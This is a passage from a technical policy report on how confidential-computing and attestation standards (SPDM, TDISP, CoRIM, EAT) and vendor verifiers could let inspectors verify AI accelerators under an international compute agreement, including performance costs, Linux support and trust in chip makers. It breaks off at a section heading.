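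185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured steps took 4.51 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.79 in confidential mode, a difference of 2.28, so handovers account for nearly all of the slowdown. Software can avoid most of it by recording a long sequence of jobs and submitting them all at once. In a synthetic test, this cut the time per step in confidential mode from 2.41 times the normal-mode time to 1.04 times.

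The second performance loss comes from NVLink encryption, and software cannot remove it. Khan and colleagues report a 10% loss of bandwidth for operations in which all the GPUs combine their results, but the speeds they list beside that figure imply a loss of 13% to 16%. Training slows more than inference because it relies heavily on these operations. Their summary gives the performance loss for training as 10% to 13%, which leaves out the 24% loss for 8-bit arithmetic.

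Nvidia's own tests give similar results for inference. On a B300 server, confidential mode reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on load and text length. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which only two of its 14 test settings reached. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found larger losses of 17.7% and 21.1% with two models.

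None of these figures includes training across several servers, which matters most for the largest AI models. Confidential mode currently blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network adapter read and write GPU memory directly. Data for another server therefore has to pass through both servers' processors and the slow encrypted buffers. Khan and colleagues did not measure the effect, but they expect TDISP to make this indirect route unnecessary once both the GPU and the network adapter support it. Until then, a rule requiring every declared chip to always run in confidential mode could make large training runs impractical.

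Signed reports add much less overhead. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay later requests. If an agreement required only periodic reports of identity and firmware, the operator might therefore avoid most of the overhead by using confidential mode only during inspections, provided it could tolerate a reset before and after each one.

### The H800 and H20 in China

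Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for sale in China under US export controls. The August 2025 release notes list the minimum firmware for both in confidential mode with one GPU per virtual machine.

| GPU | Minimum firmware |
|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 96.00.D9.00.XX |
| H800 | 96.00.5E.00.02 |
| H20 | 96.00.D0.00.06 |

Nvidia would be unlikely to publish these versions if the two chips lacked the circuits for confidential mode. Both are Hopper GPUs, so they presumably have the same fused keys and can produce the same kind of signed report as an H100. Negotiators might therefore be able to base an agreement on chips that Chinese companies already own instead of waiting for a new generation.

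The list doesn't show how those chips are set up. Their owners may never have installed the required firmware or turned on confidential mode, and a server needs a suitable Intel or AMD processor to use the mode in the supported way. The entries also cover only one GPU per virtual machine. For Protected PCIe, the release notes give only the firmware version listed for the H100 and H200, and don't mention the H800 or H20.

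A GPU listed in one Nvidia document may also be missing from another. Nvidia's supported-platforms page for confidential containers, a way of packaging protected software, includes the H100, H200 and B200 but neither variant made for China. The release notes for driver 595.71.05 list the H800 among the GPUs that a host can assign to a virtual machine, but this ordinary function works without confidential computing. The same list contains the A800, an earlier variant for China that has no confidential mode because it belongs to the Ampere generation, which came before Hopper.

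A small trial would provide stronger evidence than the documents. The owner of one H800 and one H20 could install the listed firmware, start each chip in confidential mode and return a signed report from each containing the inspector's nonce. The inspector would also need Nvidia's reference files for those exact firmware versions. Nvidia's compatibility matrix lists the status of these files, so the negotiators could check it before asking for the trial.

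## Support in CPU platforms and in other makers' accelerators

A GPU that supports TDISP in hardware needs a CPU that implements the host side of the protocol. Four processor families have designs for the host side: TDX Connect for Intel, SEV-TIO for AMD, device assignment for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), and CoVE-IO for RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may build chips for. All four follow the PCIe specification, so the same GPU should in principle work with any of them.

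The designs differ mainly in where the TSM runs. An inspector who relies on TDISP has to trust the TSM as well as the GPU, so they need to know who wrote the TSM and which version is running.

### Where the TSM runs

On Intel's processors, the TSM is the TDX module, software that runs in a protected CPU mode where the hypervisor cannot reach it. In Intel's 2022 design, a helper virtual machine called the TDX Provision Agent set up the SPDM session. This seems to have changed, as *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* (Xu, 2026) describes a TDX module that manages both SPDM and IDE, using new "Extensions" for long-running jobs that the host must be able to interrupt.

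The module can also be updated while the machine is running, according to the Linux patch *coco/tdx-host* by Gao, Williams and Xu. The TSM that accepted a GPU in January may therefore be a different version by June, so an inspector should check the module's version in every attestation report.

AMD's TSM is firmware on a separate security processor inside the chip. In the Linux code in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, the host gives the security processor the PCIe addresses of the device and its root port, along with memory buffers for requests, responses and results. The security processor writes each SPDM message into the request buffer, and the host delivers it to the device's mailbox and returns the response.

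Arm puts its TSM in the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), which, like Intel's module, runs in a protected CPU mode. A confidential virtual machine on Arm is called a realm. Kumar K.V (2026), in *coco/TSM*, sets out how a realm accepts a device:

1. The realm asks for the device to be locked.
2. It reads the device's certificates, SPDM negotiation messages, measurements and interface report from copies that the host keeps.
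3. It checks these copies against hashes from the RMM.
4. It checks that the register addresses in the interface report match its own memory map.
5. It moves the interface to RUN and only then lets the device read and write its private memory.

Arm's design also lets the realm request new measurements from the device, so a program in the realm could refresh them just before it reports to the inspectorate.

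The shared Linux code is meant to serve four designs, including RISC-V's CoVE-IO, and Kardashevskiy lists RISC-V among the partners developing that code. But Williams (2025), in *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, counts only three vendor implementations, and the engineers he thanks work on AMD, Intel and Arm. RISC-V appears to be the furthest from a working product.

| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO | Arm CCA | RISC-V CoVE-IO |
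|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the link keys | TDX module | Security processor | RMM | A TSM, as TDISP requires |
| Who runs SPDM | TDX module; a helper virtual machine in the 2022 design | Security processor | RMM | A TSM |
| What the virtual machine receives | Device information from the hypervisor, which it checks against the TSM's hash | Interface report and TDISP status; certificates and measurements planned for a later phase | Host's copies of the evidence, which it checks against the RMM's hashes | Not established |
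| Hardware | Xeon 6 with performance cores has IDE | EPYC 9005 has IDE | RMM specification still in beta in April 2026 | Not established |
| Standard Linux | Link encryption under review in July 2026 | Link encryption merged in 6.19; patches for the virtual machine posted in February 2026 | Patches for the virtual machine posted for comment in April 2026 | No driver among the three implementations |

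### Why each architecture needs its own driver

Linux runs on most servers, and its developers work in public, so its source code is a good record of how far TDISP implementation has progressed. The code also includes an explanation of why each processor still needs separate software despite the common standard.

TDISP specifies the messages between the TSM and the device but not how an operating system communicates with the TSM, so each CPU maker's arrangement needs its own driver. Linux reaches AMD's security processor as a PCI device and sends it commands through memory buffers. Intel's TDX module is not a device, so Linux creates a dummy device to represent it and calls the module with special processor instructions. Arm's version will probably use a dummy device too.

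Williams gives two reasons why Linux should not run SPDM and install the link keys itself, though using one program for every processor might be simpler. First, the host's copy of Linux belongs to the operator, whom the confidential virtual machine does not trust, and the virtual machine must later be able to query the TSM directly: "can you certify this device?" Second, only one of the architectures provides a public method for an operating system to put keys into the root port. That architecture is probably Intel's, since Intel has published a programming guide for its key hardware.

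Much of the code can still be shared. In the version that Linux adopted, the two biggest shared files contain 1,715 lines and AMD's three new driver files contain 1,392. Intel's proposed series adds about 2,200 lines, some of it general preparation for the TDX module. This is a modest amount of code for an operating system, but developers took a long time to agree on it. In March 2025, Williams pointed out that companies were solving the same problems differently in their private versions of the code. He warned that standard Linux would need several more development cycles to have a complete solution for even one vendor.

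Williams notes that each device's DSM also has its own quirks in how it moves between TDISP states. Two accelerators that support TDISP may therefore need different handling, and an inspectorate would have to test its software on every accelerator model covered by an agreement.

People from competing companies agreed on the shared code. Its main authors represent Intel, AMD and Arm, and Jonathan Cameron reviewed the core patches from a Huawei address, according to *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5*. The review shows that a Chinese company had an engineer who knew the host-side code well enough to approve it, which could be useful if the Chinese government had to assess a proposal based on TDISP. It does not show whether Huawei's own accelerators support TDISP.

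### What Linux had merged by mid-2026

Linux 6.19 was the first version to include the shared TSM code. Williams submitted the code in December 2025 along with AMD's driver, which sets up an SPDM session and encrypts the PCIe link. The Intel and Arm drivers depended on other unfinished work and were not included in that version.

The merged code lets the host's administrator connect a device to the TSM by writing to a file. Other files show the result:

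- "authenticated" shows whether the device is connected to the TSM;
- "dsm" shows which part of the device contains its security manager;
- "bound" shows whether the interface has left the unlocked state;
- "available_secure_streams" shows how many more encrypted links a group of PCIe ports can support.

None of these files would be good evidence for an inspector, because the operator controls the system that displays them. They could also mislead an honest reader, since the "bound" file has the same content whether the interface is locked, running or in the error state. The number of available links is worth checking before anyone drafts a rule, because some processors may not have enough for eight GPUs and all the network adapters in a server.

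Link encryption has some use without the rest of TDISP. Williams compares it with memory encryption, since it may protect against someone who inserts a device into the link to record the traffic. But it isn't enough for a confidential virtual machine to accept a GPU, because the virtual machine's own copy of Linux must also lock, check and start the interface. Linux 6.19 contains only an outline of the functions that do this.

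As of the fifth test version of Linux 7.2, the main TSM file had not changed since November 2025, and the functions for the virtual machine were still placeholders. AMD's February 2026 patches would implement those functions on its processors. With the patches, a user in the virtual machine writes to one file to lock the device and to another to accept it, then loads the ordinary driver, and the device can use private memory immediately. Kardashevskiy had tried the patches on physical devices. However, both his patches and Arm's depend on additions to the shared code that were not in the main file, so a standard 7.2 test version almost certainly could not run either set.

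Intel's Linux support is further behind than its early role in designing these standards would suggest. In March 2026, Xu aimed to get Intel's patch series into Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive", but the series was still under review on 4 July. Even when merged, it will provide only link encryption.

Operators may use the function even where standard Linux lacks support for it, because AMD publishes its own version with further host support and a large cloud company can maintain a private one. An inspectorate would still have reason to prefer standard Linux. Inspectors could build it from public source code and compare its hash with the one in the processor's report. To check a private version the same way, they would first need the operator or the chip maker to hand over its source.

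Another limit in the merged code could affect an agreement. Francis (2026), in *Support connecting to PCIe CMA devices*, found that the shared TSM code does not work with devices that support SPDM but neither IDE nor TDISP. He proposed a workaround in May but thought it inelegant, and he was still asking for a better idea in mid-June. Many chips in an inspection might be of this kind. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs avoid the problem because Nvidia's driver opens the SPDM session without the TSM code, but another maker would need to write a similar driver.

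The other limit applies to messages from the virtual machine. The host passes them to the TSM without interpreting them, but Linux requires each request to fit one of a fixed set of purposes and blocks everything else by default. If an agreement relied on a new kind of request, such as one for an operation count, the host's copy of Linux might need a change to let it through.

### Intel's interoperability test

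Intel's *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* tests whether a device's SPDM, IDE and TDISP functions work with an Intel root port and Intel's TSM. It is meant to help device makers find incompatibilities before a product ships, such as a chip that accepts the link keys but rejects the lock request.

The utility covers the whole chain of specifications, each in particular versions:

| Specification | Versions |
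|---|---|
| SPDM | 1.2.2 |
| Encrypted messages over SPDM | 1.1.1 |
| PCI Express | 6.0.1, 6.1 and 6.2 |
| DOE, the mailbox | 1.0 and 1.1 |
| CMA, the use of SPDM on PCIe | 1.0 and 1.1 |
| Compute Express Link (CXL), a related connection over the same wiring | 3.0 and 3.1 |

"Supports TDISP" would therefore be even vaguer in a treaty than "SPDM" without a version number. A drafter could instead attach a table like this one and require every declared chip to pass a test against it.

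Such a test would have to go further than Intel's. Passing Intel's test shows that a device works with Intel's hardware, so the maker would need to test it again with AMD's security processor and Arm's RMM. Intel describes the utility as a tool for interoperability, not as a certification scheme, and names no products that have passed. More importantly, a device can exchange every message correctly and still report a false firmware hash. An inspectorate would want tests that try to make the device misbehave. Inspectors could change a frozen address register and see whether the interface enters the error state, or load altered firmware and see whether the measurement changes.

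The Linux developers also have sample code that emulates a TSM, a PCIe bus and a device entirely in software, so engineers can test the shared code without any company's hardware. Technical teams from two governments could use it to develop inspection software together before either side revealed a real chip.

### AMD's accelerators

AMD's public claims about security are more detailed for its processors than for its accelerators. Anyone can read the SEV-TIO specification and the Linux driver for the processors, but AMD's marketing documents for its Instinct accelerators, the main competitors to Nvidia's GPUs, describe security functions in general terms.

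AMD (2025) advertises secure boot for the MI350 series, a way to recover from bad firmware, and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a standard method for deriving a chip's keys at start-up. Each stage of the start-up code computes a secret from the previous secret and a hash of the next stage's code:

next secret = function(current secret, hash of the next stage's code)

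With DICE, changing the code also changes the later secrets and the keys that depend on them. A chip with DICE therefore has the keys and certificates that SPDM needs, and the method fits SPDM's alias model well. But DICE does not define the messages between a chip and a verifier. An MI350 could send its evidence over SPDM or through AMD's own software, so DICE support alone does not show which one it uses.

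AMD says its newer Helios rack, which uses the MI400 series, has device-level attestation. Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* adds that the MI400 series offers secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs. Neither claim names a protocol.

AMD has documented SPDM thoroughly for a different product, the Alveo MA35D video-processing card. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* explains how the company turns the card's expected measurements into a signed file in the CoRIM format, with each entry keyed to an SPDM measurement index so that a verifier can match the card's responses to the file automatically. AMD evidently knows how to build and document such a system, so a negotiator could reasonably ask it for equally specific claims about Instinct, which it has not made.

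### Google, Amazon, Intel and Chinese makers

None of the Linux work, DMTF's membership list or CERT/CC's notice about the IDE flaws establishes whether Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Intel's accelerators, Huawei's Ascend or the chips of Cambricon and other Chinese companies support SPDM or TDISP. A drafter should treat support in these chips as unknown.

| Accelerator | Documented security functions | SPDM | TDISP |
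|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI350 | Secure boot, DICE identity, attestation | Not established | Not established |
| AMD Instinct MI400 and Helios | Secure boot, device attestation, encrypted links between GPUs | Not established | Not established |
| AMD Alveo MA35D (video) | SPDM measurements with CoRIM reference values | Yes | Not established |
| Intel accelerators, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | Not established | Not established | Not established |
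| Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and other Chinese chips | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The owner of a single card could determine much of its SPDM and TDISP support in an afternoon. A PCIe device lists its optional features in its configuration registers, so ordinary software can check for a DOE mailbox that accepts SPDM, the IDE function and the TDISP flag. If the mailbox exists, the owner can send GET_VERSION and GET_CAPABILITIES requests to find out whether the device can sign measurements. A negative result would rule out only SPDM over PCIe, since the chip might still use SPDM over the server's management bus or its maker's own scheme.

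The documented support is not enough to calculate what share of the world's AI accelerators could take part in an agreement today. The calculation requires the number of installed chips of each model and a definite answer about each maker's support, and too many of those answers are missing. AMD states that eight of the ten largest AI organisations use Instinct GPUs, but this counts customers rather than chips. The share would also depend on what the agreement required. Nvidia's H100 would count if the requirement was signed firmware measurements, but not if it was TDISP.

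### Links that TDISP does not cover

TDISP is part of the PCI Express standard, but much of the traffic in a large AI system never crosses a PCIe link. Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over NVLink, and Google, Amazon and Huawei connect their accelerators with their own links. In Nvidia's Grace Blackwell racks, even the link between CPU and GPU is proprietary.

A GPU in the RUN state, with a locked configuration and an encrypted PCIe link, can therefore still exchange data with other GPUs over a connection that its interface report does not describe. In the inspector's rack, 72 valid interface reports would cover the paths between the processors and the GPUs, but not whether those GPUs were also working with undeclared ones over NVLink or a similar fabric. Encrypting the fabric, as Nvidia does on the B200 and AMD claims for the MI400, prevents eavesdropping but does not let an inspector identify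 the chips at the other ends.

*SoC peripheral TDISP*, a Qualcomm presentation (Hartley, 2024), proposes a more general form of TDISP for accelerators built into the same chip as the main processor. The hypervisor would still be untrusted, and the accelerator's settings would still have to be locked. But IDE and SPDM would become optional, because it is hard to swap a component inside a chip or tap the connection to it. Hartley also wants Linux and TDISP to allow reports and measurements specific to each architecture and chip.

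This makes sense for a phone or laptop maker, but an inspector would lose the accelerator's separate signature and have to rely on what the processor reports about it. It would also replace one format with several, since each chip could use its own. If the industry moves accelerators into the same package as the processor, an agreement written around PCIe devices could become outdated within a few generations of hardware.

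SPDM can be used with more kinds of devices than TDISP because its messages can travel over many kinds of connection. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the company's sixth-generation NVLink chip among the devices that support SPDM over MCTP, the protocol for a server's internal management bus. An inspector could check the chip's identity and firmware this way, even though TDISP does not cover the data passing through it.

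## How a verifier decides whether to believe the evidence

Even if all 72 chips in the inspector's rack return signed answers, the verifier still has to decide whether they pass. For that it needs information the chips can't supply: which root certificates to trust, which certificates the maker has withdrawn, which hashes belong to genuine firmware, and what the agreement permits. For an Nvidia GPU, all of this except the terms of the agreement currently comes from Nvidia.

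### From a signed report to a verdict

The order can vary, but a verifier has to complete these steps for each chip:

1. Follow the certificate chain from the chip's key to a root certificate it already trusts.
2. Check whether the issuer has revoked any certificate in the chain.
3. Check the signature on the report and confirm that the report contains the right nonce.
4. Fetch the reference values for the chip's firmware and check who signed them.
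5. Compare the measurements with the reference values.
6. Apply a policy to the results.

Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs that records most of these steps. Each GPU's entry shows that the nonce and signature were correct, secure boot was on and debugging was off. It also lists three certificate chains, one for the chip's report and one for each of two files of reference values. The chip's chain expires at the end of 9999, but the chains for the reference files expire in October and December 2027. An inspector who came back in 2030 would presumably need Nvidia to sign those files again, even if the firmware hadn't changed.

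| Input | Source for an Nvidia GPU | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Nvidia | Anyone who can replace the verifier's copy |
| Certificate for the chip | Nvidia | Nvidia, by certifying a key that is not in a chip |
| Revocation status | Nvidia's revocation service | Nvidia, by revoking a sound certificate or keeping a bad one valid |
| Nonce | The inspector | Nobody, if the inspector picks it at random |
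| Measurements | The GPU, through its driver | Anyone who controls the chip's measuring code or has its key |
| Reference values | Nvidia's reference-value service | Nvidia, or a thief with its signing key |
| Policy | The verifier's owner | The verifier's owner |

Verifiers of Nvidia GPUs use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether certificates have been revoked. Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists three possible answers: good, revoked and unknown. Nvidia's service signs each answer, which is valid for a limited time. In Intel's sample, the status request also had its own nonce, so an operator could not replay an old "good" answer. The operator could still hide a revocation by blocking the request, for example by cutting a network cable, so the policy has to treat a missing answer as a failure.

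If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in a GPU's chain, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. This is reasonable for a cloud customer, but under a treaty the old chip would still be declared, and the inspector could no longer verify it. Nvidia can also suspend a certificate. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the verification result then contains a warning. An agreement would need a rule for chips with suspended certificates.

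One revocation can affect many chips. Nvidia says that, for the security chips in its switch trays, each manufacturing site has its own intermediate certificate, which it uses to certify individual devices. If GPU certificates work similarly and someone misused one site's key, revoking that site's certificate would also disqualify every genuine GPU certified there.

A measurement can differ from its reference value even when nobody has tampered with the device. Nvidia repairs faulty memory in some Hopper GPUs by permanently turning off a memory channel with a fuse, which changes the chip's measurements. Nvidia warned that drivers older than 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU may fail attestation. An inspector could mistake this for a violation, and the innocent explanation would come only from Nvidia. The parties would need an agreed way to investigate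 a mismatch before anyone makes an accusation.

A match also may not cover all the software a verifier expects it to. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that verification still passed with a modified kernel module loaded. A reply confirmed that the attestation does not check the kernel driver, which the IBM and Ohio State experiments had only suggested.

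The policy is the only input that the parties to a treaty can write entirely themselves. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), from the Open Compute Project (OCP), a group through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, lists some common grounds for accepting a device. Its certificates may lead to a trusted root, its owner may have a business relationship with the vendor, or its measurements may match a list. A verifier can also accept the device at first use and require later measurements to match the first. An inspectorate could use this method without any reference values from the maker, but it would detect only changes, so firmware that was already malicious on the first visit would keep passing.

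### Shared formats for evidence and reference values

A common format would let an inspectorate use much of the same software for every maker's chips. Several formats are available, but some are unfinished.

| Format | Set by | Purpose | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity Attestation Token (EAT) | IETF | Signed container for evidence or results | Finished; Proposed Standard since April 2025 |
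| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) | IETF | Reference values and endorsements | Draft 12, in the working group's last call for comments |
| Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM | Trusted Computing Group (TCG) | Measurements in a structure that matches CoRIM | In use by OCP; drafters should confirm the current revision |
| OCP profile for EAT | OCP | Fixed contents for tokens from data-centre devices | Labelled version 1.0 |

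CoRIM is a format for telling a verifier what to expect from a device. A file can name a component, its vendor and its model, and give the expected hash or the lowest acceptable security version number. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) also allows reference values for undesired states, so an inspectorate could publish a list of forbidden firmware in the same format.

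CoRIM's endorsements could be even more useful for a treaty. An endorsement adds a fact that the chip doesn't report, such as a test result or certification, and can be made conditional on the chip's state. The maker could sign a reference value giving the hash of firmware release 5, and a joint review body could then sign an endorsement that firmware with that hash has passed its review. If the policy required both, the maker could not get new firmware accepted without the review body's endorsement.

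Employees of Nvidia, Arm and Huawei helped write CoRIM, so engineers on both sides already know the format. But a treaty that required only "CoRIM" would be ambiguous until the IETF finishes the specification. Nvidia's files for its network devices follow draft 6 and may change when the final version appears. According to the IETF's wiki, Nvidia's public reference-value service also supplies some files in an older format, SWID.

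*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9711, defines a general format for signed claims. A token can carry evidence from a chip or a verdict from a verifier. The claims may include a device's configuration, certifications and GPS location, though a signed location is only as reliable as the component that supplied it. Because no single set of claims suits every purpose, the IETF expects each industry to write profiles that specify the required claims and algorithms.

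The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* covers data-centre devices, including accelerators. It builds on TCG's binding, which specifies how to describe SPDM measurements by component, vendor and model. A verifier can then match the measurements directly to CoRIM entries without needing to know what measurement index 4 means on each product. The token also contains the nonce and has its own signature, so an inspector could check it without the full SPDM message log.

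OCP's profile requires only four claims: the nonce, the debug status, the profile's identifier and the measurements. The device's identity, its uptime and the number of times it has started are optional. A start count would help an inspector who suspects that the operator restarted a chip with other firmware between visits, but OCP warns that the optional claims usually can't be verified. The profile also permits only one signature algorithm, ECDSA with P-384. OCP already plans a separate profile for post-quantum signatures, and a government that wanted Chinese algorithms would also need a separate one.

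A verifier could still accept existing chips that use other formats. *Attestation*, a specification from the open-source firmware project OpenPRoT, describes a verifier that reads OCP tokens directly and uses plug-ins to translate evidence in other formats. An inspectorate could do the same, but it would have to review and update a plug-in for each maker's format.

### Three ways to run the check

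The simplest arrangement is Nvidia's cloud-based Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). The user sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS, which fetches the reference values, compares the evidence with them and returns a signed result. Nvidia labels this option "most secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That may be true for a customer who already trusts Nvidia, but a treaty verifier would be relying on the chip's maker for the verdict.

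Using NRAS could also let Nvidia learn which chips an inspectorate was checking and from which network. Under Nvidia's terms for the research version of its attestation services, the company collects the user's IP address and information about the GPU, including its unique identity key. Nvidia's *Deployment Guide* says that users will eventually need an access key from Nvidia, which the company could presumably withdraw.

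In the second arrangement, the inspectorate runs the verifier on its own computer, so it can read the code, apply its own policy and keep the results private. But Nvidia's local verifier still downloads reference values and revocation answers from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores copies of both on the customer's premises for sites without a network connection. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it. An inspectorate could save the public reference files itself, but it could not rely on stored revocation answers for long because they expire.

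A third-party verification service can still depend on Nvidia. Intel Trust Authority itself checks the evidence from Intel's processor, but by default it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, NRAS, and includes the result in its own signed token. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, but it still gets its reference values and revocation data from Nvidia. Trustee, an open-source verifier, also sends GPU evidence to NRAS when users set it up as Nvidia describes.

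| | NRAS | Local verifier | Intel Trust Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the GPU evidence | Nvidia | The inspectorate | Nvidia by default; Intel with its local option |
| Who supplies reference values and revocation data | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Use without a network | No | With stored copies, while they remain valid | No |
| Who could cause a false pass | Nvidia | Nvidia, through false inputs, or whoever controls the verifier | Nvidia or Intel |

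If an inspectorate sent the same evidence to all three, every result would depend on Nvidia's view of which firmware is genuine. The local verifier is still the best starting point, because the inspectorate can replace Nvidia's inputs one at a time with its own. Nvidia explicitly supports third-party verifiers for its networking devices.

### The dispute over the H20

China has already shown that it may not accept Nvidia's word about a chip. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 and told it to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

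Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial. He also rejected "kill switches" and argued that building in such functions would create weaknesses hackers could exploit.

The regulator published no technical evidence, and it may have had commercial motives, since China was promoting its own chips at the time. But Nvidia could not have disproved the allegation with a signed report from an H20, because official firmware with a back door would still match the official hash, and a back door in the circuits might not affect any measurement. To answer the allegation with evidence, Nvidia would have had to let someone China trusted examine the firmware and the chip's design.

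The dispute also shows that China may object to functions an inspector would want. A chip that reported its location to an inspectorate could look much like the tracking the regulator complained about. China might be more willing to accept location reporting if its own engineers had reviewed the code and the chip reported only to a body China helped run.

### What two rival states would need

The likely form of deception depends on which government the chip maker answers to. If the United States inspects a Chinese data centre full of Nvidia chips, the Chinese operator can't get false certificates from Nvidia, but the US government could press Nvidia to revoke genuine ones so that a compliant data centre fails. If China inspects an American data centre, Nvidia could certify keys that exist only in software, and a server could then use them to answer attestation requests as if it had 72 chips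 that don't exist. With Huawei's chips, the two governments' positions would be reversed.

Each side would first need the genuine root certificates of every maker covered by the agreement. These are public, so the parties could print the certificates' hashes in an annex. This would stop an operator from substituting a false root, but it would not stop a maker from misusing the real one.

To detect false certificates, OCP recommends auditing how many certificates the maker signs. If a factory produced 10,000 chips but signed 10,050 certificates, for example, it would have to account for the extra 50. Those certificates might belong to scrapped chips or to keys held in software. Auditors would need access to the signing equipment and the production records, and they could still miss certificates signed with an undeclared copy of the key.

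A maker could also impersonate a chip without issuing a false certificate if the factory kept a copy of the secret from which the chip derives its identity key. OCP allows the factory to generate this secret and load it into the chip, but recommends that the chip generate it instead. OCP also requires the maker to report which method it used. An agreement could therefore accept only chips that generate their own secrets, though someone would still have to confirm that the maker's report is true.

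The parties would also need a way to act on certificates they suspect are false. They can't leave this to the chip's maker, because the maker may be suspected of issuing them. A joint body could keep its own list of rejected certificates, which every verifier would check along with the maker's list. It could also review the maker's revocations, so that a chip wouldn't count as a violation just because its maker had revoked its certificate.

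### A second certificate from an international body

An international body could rely less on the chip's maker by issuing its own certificate for each chip and storing it in a spare SPDM slot. The Open Compute Project is drafting a specification for a similar commercial arrangement, in which a data-centre operator, a tenant and the maker can all have certificates on the same chip. The contributors include engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom.

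The international body would have to trust the maker's certificates only when it enrolled each chip. If someone later stole Nvidia's root key, or Nvidia began to certify fake chips, the body would still recognise the chips it had already enrolled. It could also use other evidence at enrolment, for example by having inspectors watch the chips arrive from the factory and query each one before the operator installs it.

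The request for a new certificate must come from the right chip. SPDM's GET_CSR command retrieves such a request from a device, but the request is signed only with the key it names, so an operator could submit a key from a software imitation. OCP's draft has the device wrap the request in an Entity Attestation Token (EAT) that contains a nonce and is signed with a key the issuer already trusts.

The issuer can also choose which of the chip's keys to certify. If it certifies a key derived from the firmware, the certificate stops working when the firmware changes, which would give an inspectorate an automatic check. But the certificate works again once the operator restores the old firmware, so this check would not reveal a temporary change between visits.

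In Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust, one identity key depends on both a factory secret and random data that the owner can add after delivery. A maker with only the factory secret could not calculate this key. The inspectorate would have to supervise the addition of the random data, because an operator who knew it could work with the maker to reconstruct the key.

OCP's draft isn't ready to serve as the basis for an agreement. Several parts are still marked "TODO", including the instructions for issuing certificates, and revocation is out of scope. Nvidia also doesn't support attestation certificates from other issuers on the external security chips covered by its networking documentation, which rules the idea out on those chips (Nvidia, 2026). The documentation doesn't establish whether its GPUs have the same limit, so negotiators would have to ask. For chips that can't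 store a second certificate, the international body could keep the certificates itself, since a verifier needs only a signature from the chip's certified key.

### Several verifiers and reproducible firmware

The two governments could each run their own verifier on the same evidence, perhaps with a third run by a neutral state, and accept a chip only if all of them pass it. They would need to agree on the nonce. If one government picked it alone, the other might suspect that it had told the operator in advance. They could instead each contribute a random number:

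nonce = hash(number from state A followed by number from state B)

Two governments can each choose a random number and hash the two together with SHA-256, which produces the 32-byte nonce that SPDM requires. As long as one government keeps its number secret until the check begins, nobody can prepare an answer in advance. Both governments can then verify the same signature from the device.

Several verifiers protect against a rigged or faulty verdict, but not against a false input that they all share. If every verifier uses Nvidia's reference values, each will pass whatever firmware Nvidia has approved. Independent reference values have to come from the source code, and this requires reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. The parties could proceed as follows:

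1. The maker gives reviewers from both sides the firmware's source code and build tools, perhaps in a supervised room.
2. The reviewers examine the code for back doors and serious bugs.
3. Each side compiles the code on its own computer.
4. If the results are identical, both sides calculate the hash that the chip should report.
5. Both sign that hash as a reference value.

The fifth step fits the planned CoRIM format, which has a section on files with more than one signature. OCP's profile also has an optional field that can direct a verifier to outside endorsements, such as those from OCP SAFE, a programme of independent security reviews for device firmware. Commercial buyers can therefore already link a third party's review to a device's evidence, though a review for a cloud company would not necessarily look for a back door that a government had ordered.

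The first step would be the hardest. Nvidia distributes its main GPU firmware as compiled binaries and treats the source code as proprietary. It might refuse to show the source code to Chinese reviewers, and the US government might forbid it to. Huawei and the Chinese government could do the same with American reviewers. The parties could limit the review to the small part of the firmware that takes and signs the measurements, provided the rest of the firmware could not interfere with it. Reviewers would have to repeat the work for every update. An agreement would therefore also need a deadline for reviewing urgent security fixes, because an operator waiting for approval might have to choose between running vulnerable firmware and running unapproved firmware.

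Reproducible builds also can't show that the manufacturer built the chip, including its root of trust, as designed. Reviewers could use a microscope to compare a small random sample of chips with the design files. This is difficult for modern processors and destroys the sampled chips, so it could provide only statistical assurance about the rest.

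## What attestation is worth when the chip's owner is the suspect

Even with reviewed firmware and trusted root certificates, an inspector depends on secret keys inside machines that the suspect owns. Confidential computing was built for customers of a cloud company, which has a reputation to lose and uses guards and cameras to keep most people away from the hardware. Under a treaty, the suspect owns the building, employs the guards and can spend as long as it likes taking a server apart.

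### What the makers exclude

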